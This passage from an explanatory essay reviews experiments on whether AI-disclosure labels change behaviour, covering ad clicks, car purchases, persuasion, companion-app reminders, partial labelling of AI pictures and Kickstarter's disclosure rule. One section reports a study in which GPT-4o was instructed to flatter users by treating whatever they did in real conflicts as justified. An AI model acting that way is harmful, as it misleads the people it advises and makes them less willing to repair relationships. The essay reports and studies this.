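Evidence on advertising is just as mixed. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes eight 2026 studies by Patil and Rice that combined data from Meta with experiments. Disclosure reduced the share of people who clicked on an ad by 2.23 percentage points. That would be nearly half the clicks if 5% of people normally clicked, but about a ninth if 20% did. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the ad emphasised the efficiency of machines.

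In a field test by researchers at New York University and Emory University, telling people that an ad was AI-generated cut the click rate by about 31.5%, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports an industry study of 900 Americans in which none of four label formats hurt ad performance, at least for well-made ads. If participants were split evenly among the four formats and an unlabelled version, each group had about 180 people, too few to rule out a modest drop.

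Someone who skips an ad is usually rejecting the product rather than the AI. A shopper who ignores a handmade bowl because AI drew the picture in the ad may have made a reasonable guess about the bowl's quality, or may have missed a good bowl.

An experiment with car buyers comes closer to oversight. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues worked with a large online car marketplace in Asia from November 2024 to August 2025 and randomly assigned 152,634 shoppers to seven groups of about 21,800. Six groups saw a summary of other customers' reviews on each car's page. The summary listed either strengths and weaknesses or only strengths, and credited AI, a human editor or nobody.

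| Review summary | Dealer appointments | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,741 | 60 |
| Balanced, no label | 1,752 | 70 |
| Balanced, "Human Editor-Generated" | 1,709 | 97 |
| Balanced, "AI-Generated" | 2,164 | 38 |
| Positive only, no label | 1,934 | 85 |
| Positive only, "Human Editor-Generated" | 1,905 | 110 |
| Positive only, "AI-Generated" | 1,768 | 87 |

When the summary was balanced, the AI label raised appointments by almost a quarter and cut purchases by nearly half. The purchase numbers are small, but chance would rarely produce a gap this wide. Choi and colleagues also conclude that the AI label increases purchases when the summary contains only praise. Purchases were higher with labeled praise than with no summary, but 87 cars sold with the label and 85 sold with the same praise unlabeled.

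Shoppers who saw the AI label on a balanced summary asked a dealer more often and bought less readily. Choi and colleagues suggest that people assume AI has worked through all the reviews and therefore take its list of weaknesses more seriously. If so, the label made shoppers trust the summary more, and their caution, though it resembled oversight of the AI, was about the car. They would have given the same trust to a summary with invented weaknesses.

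The title's claim that disclosure "backfires" also reflects the seller's point of view. Cars on the site cost about $62,000 on average, and some people who didn't buy may have avoided an expensive mistake, though the experiment didn't measure whether they did.

### Arguments that persuade with or without a label

Many supporters of AI labels hope the labels will make people harder to persuade. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, saw a message in favour of it, and rated their support again. Each participant saw one of four policies on which few people had firm views, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told one group that the author was an expert AI model, told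 another that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. Among those who saw a label, 92% believed it (94.6% for the AI label alone, according to a preprint). The label had no significant effect on how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

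Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling a message as AI had no significant effect on how persuasive it was, and the margin of error is fairly narrow. They estimate that the label changed the message's effect by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the lower end, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's influence. Older people may be an exception. They were about three points less persuaded by a message labelled as AI than by one labelled as human, but the difference was only just significant.

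Without the label, only 31% of people thought AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had and the rest were unsure. The AI label therefore gave most people who saw it new information about the author, but it made no measurable difference to their views.

This may not be a failure of oversight, because the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, and a sound argument is no worse because a machine produced it. The experiment didn't test whether a label would help people resist a false message, since none was meant to be false. The messages were also impersonal and relied on evidence. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to reduce persuasion more when a message sounds human, like the Reddit comment from an invented rape survivor.

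Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labeling an article as AI-generated can lower people's opinion of the article without changing their opinion of its subject. In mid-2024, 3,861 adults in Britain, from a random sample, read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, formatted as a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a line saying that ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were slightly less interested in the policy, but they supported it as much as the other readers did.

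That result is weaker evidence about persuasion than the American one. Everyone read an article and nobody rated the policy beforehand, so it is unclear whether the article persuaded anyone. Many people may have already made up their minds about basic income.

Labels can also change what people share without making them better at telling true posts from false ones. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels on AI pictures made people less willing to believe and share posts even when the claims were true. A notice that AI recommended a story may instead lead people to share more of both true and false news. Ma, Dennis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Recommendations Amplify the Sharing of True and Fake News* that this happens because the notice encourages quick, intuitive judgments.

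### Warnings about flattery

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually know it is AI, so a notice that repeats this gives them nothing to act on. A warning about how the chatbot tends to behave might be more useful. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people, each of whom discussed a real conflict in their life with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to be sycophantic by treating whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified. Earlier experiments had found that such conversations make people less willing to repair a relationship.

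Three of the four groups saw a banner above the chat for the whole conversation. The table gives the differences from the group without a banner as Cohen's d.

| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | no significant change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| AI that may "validate you even when you are wrong" | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
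| The same, plus a warning of harm to relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The plain notice had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less, think it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But the last two columns show the outcomes that mattered for the other person in the conflict, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

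The study doesn't quite prove that the warnings were useless. Ibrahim and colleagues decided beforehand that an effect smaller than 0.15 would be too small to matter. For people's belief that they were right, the margins of error for both stronger warnings reach about 0.2, so these warnings may have had a small but worthwhile benefit, though not a large one.

Flattery may be unusually hard to resist. Ibrahim and colleagues cite older research in which people were influenced by compliments they recognised as insincere. Their own participants felt just as understood by the chatbot with a warning as without one. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters its users but assume that it is right in their own case. The shoppers who mostly chose sponsored books despite a warning and labels may have reasoned similarly.

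If a company measured only trust, it could report that its warning worked because users thought less of the chatbot, even though they still followed its advice. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest changing the model itself, for example so that it asks questions or presents the other person's view before it takes sides. This would protect users who never read a banner, but the developer would have to be willing to offer a chatbot that people may enjoy less.

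### Reminders in companion apps

Some US states require companion apps to remind users that they are talking to an AI. The argument for these reminders is that people can know a fact and still lose sight of it, especially after weeks of friendly conversation. Children may need more than one notice in any case.

One argument against repeated reminders is that the plain banner in the flattery experiment changed nothing, even though it stayed on the screen throughout. Most users of a companion app also haven't forgotten that it is software, and the reminders could teach them to dismiss more important warnings in the same place.

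Reminders could also hurt some people. Someone who talks to a chatbot because she has nobody else would be told repeatedly that she isn't talking to a person. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which found that AI can help people feel heard but that an AI label reduces this benefit. The heaviest users, who may include the loneliest, would see the most reminders. A badly timed reminder might lead a distressed person to stop talking without giving her anyone else to talk to.

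That harm is plausible but unproven. In the flattery experiment, none of the banners made people feel significantly less understood or cared for. But the experiment used an eight-turn conversation about one conflict, so it can't settle whether reminders harm or help people who talk to a companion for months.

Timing might matter more than repetition. A notice makes sense when a user asks whether she is talking to a person, or makes plans with the chatbot that only a person could keep. After several hours, a crisis line number or a suggestion to take a break would at least give her something to do. Lawmakers may prefer a fixed schedule because an inspector can easily test it, whereas a rule that depends on the conversation requires the company to judge what the user believes.

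### Posts without a label

When platforms label some AI pictures, people may assume the others are real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this in April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each saw 12 posts, half with news photographs and half with pictures that AI had made or altered, and rated whether the event shown had really happened. One group saw three of the six AI pictures labeled "AI-generated", a second saw three labeled "Misleading", and a third saw no labels.

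An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the picture that carried it by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. A "misleading" label lowered belief by about the same amount. Belief in unlabeled pictures was about 0.02 higher in the groups that had seen labels on other pictures.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of whether partial labelling does more good than harm. Auditors found in August 2026 that platforms had labelled about a third of the deepfakes on risky topics, or one for every two left unlabelled. Belief in the labelled fake would fall by 0.09 and belief in each of the other two would rise by 0.02, so total belief in the three would fall by about 0.05. Partial labelling would do more harm than good only if there were about five or more unlabelled fakes for each labelled one.

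The true balance in this experiment may be better than that. Belief rose most clearly for the genuine photographs (0.024), where more belief is welcome. The rise for unlabelled AI pictures was 0.011, which could be due to chance.

But the estimate counts all fakes equally, and the unlabelled ones are likely to include those whose makers removed the identifying marks to deceive people. The effect could also grow if people came to expect every fake to be labelled. Pawelczyk and colleagues point to a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, in which warnings on some false headlines made people believe the unmarked ones more. The side effect in that study was about a third the size of the intended effect, compared with a fifth in Germany. The German participants were also well educated, with an average age of 31.

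Platforms could reduce the problem by telling people that their apps recognise only some AI pictures. This would give viewers a reason to doubt the ones the apps miss, though it might also lead them to doubt genuine pictures.

### Telling people how good a system is

An AI label doesn't show how accurate a system is. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about quality helps people choose between good and bad systems. They gave 330 people 30 decisions each, such as whether a patch of skin looked cancerous or whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand the question to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

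Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy rating. Every good system had a high rating, but so did a third of the bad ones, to represent products that do well in tests but badly in practice. The number of bad systems varied between groups.

| Bad systems out of ten | Highly rated systems that were good | Extra correct answers out of ten with ratings |
|---|---|---|
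| 3 | 7 of 8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 0.3 (not significant) |

Ratings changed which AI systems people chose, but not how often they used AI. Participants avoided many of the bad systems, as appropriate reliance requires, and few of the AI labels discussed above came close to achieving this. But when nearly all the systems were bad, most of the highly rated ones were bad too, and the ratings helped very little.

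A further 30 people saw a second rating that revealed the one good system among nine bad ones. They got about three more answers out of ten right than people who saw only names. But they used AI in only 58% of decisions, even though very few of them could have matched a system that was right nine times out of ten. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

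Everyone in this experiment knew the systems were AI, so the experiment didn't compare a quality rating with a bare AI notice for people who hadn't known. It still gives a good reason to prefer ratings where people have a choice. Without ratings, participants learned very little about how many of the systems were bad, even after 30 rounds with immediate feedback, and real users seldom get feedback that quickly.

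Ratings are useful only if someone measures quality honestly, but companies have an incentive to publish the tests on which they did best. A job applicant can't choose which program ranks her, but a published error rate might give her grounds for a complaint.

### Rules compared with labels

All these experiments test notices that researchers showed to people. A disclosure mandate also changes who discloses, what they write and perhaps whether they use AI at all, so its effects could be quite different. The closest test of a mandate comes from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which since August 2023 has required creators to explain how they use AI.

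Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared the change in funding for AI projects after the rule with the change for other projects over the same period. They estimate that the rule reduced the money AI projects raised by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%. Together, these figures suggest that the average pledge per backer also fell by about a fifth.

Backers can refuse in a way that matters to the creator by withholding money. They also seem to have responded to information in the disclosures that a two-word label could not have given them. Projects lost more when AI did more of the work, and less when the disclosure was detailed and seemed sincere. A very upbeat tone made things worse, apparently because backers suspected the creator of overselling the AI. Four online experiments supported these patterns.

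The size of the effect is less certain. Wang and Liang used keywords to find AI projects from both before and after the rule. Creators who used AI before August 2023 without saying so might not have used any of those words, so the earlier group was probably mostly people who were already open about AI. The kinds of projects that used AI may also have changed, since the technology was spreading quickly that year.

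Kickstarter and TikTok wrote their own rules and can remove a project or post that breaks them. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of China's, California's or the European Union's laws on what people do. The EU's rules are too recent to evaluate. California's bot law is older, but researchers would need to know how many undisclosed bots there were before and after it, and these are hard to count because they are undisclosed.

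Enforcement figures don't show whether viewers who see labels behave any differently. The blogger jeffxiong reports in *The Label Mandate* that seven Chinese platforms together removed about 4,871 videos for violations within one week. This shows that the platforms were enforcing the rules, but not how many unlabelled videos remained.

*The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 760 people in simulated versions of TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili. Ambiguous AI labels made people avoid content more than clear labels or no labels did. If viewers in China find the country's label for suspected AI content ambiguous, they may avoid posts with that label more than posts labeled as definitely AI-made.

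A national law is hard to evaluate because it usually applies to everyone on the same day, which leaves no similar group to compare. A randomised trial can avoid this problem. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* (2026), a randomised trial that researchers at Hunan University registered in January 2026, would compare labelling regimes on a large knowledge-sharing platform. However, it would test a platform's labels, not a legal duty with penalties.

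The US laws on companion chatbots may offer a better opportunity to study this because they take effect at different times, so researchers could compare states before and after each date. Researchers could count complaints, cancelled accounts and requests for help, which are much closer to oversight than likes are. But they would need figures from before the laws take effect, and the companies hold most of those.

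### Whether the effects last

Most experiments measure people's reactions to a label only once. Over time, people may stop minding that AI made something, or they may stop noticing the label.

Some evidence suggests that familiarity reduces the penalty for AI. In the basic income experiment, half the participants first read a short text about generative AI and its use in news. On the reported figures, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points among these people and about 0.24 among the others. Wang and colleagues had expected the text to make the label more damaging, and suggest that it instead made AI seem more normal. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* describes a field experiment in which disclosure hurt highly realistic virtual influencers (computer-made characters with social media accounts), but the effect reversed among people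 who had dealt with such characters before.

Creative writing may be different. *Selling Advice* (Lewis, 2026) summarises 16 experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans, in which 27,491 people consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had helped produce it. Readers may care more about whether a poem has a human author than whether a news report does. If so, familiarity with AI wouldn't necessarily change their minds.

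None of this evidence comes from tracking the same people as labels become common in their feeds. Kunz, Le and colleagues, who study disclosure in advertising, say it is an open question what will happen once consumers stop noticing the badges. Engagement figures alone can't answer it, because likes would recover whether people had stopped minding AI or stopped noticing the label. Researchers could tell the difference by asking viewers, a few minutes after they close the app, which posts were labeled.
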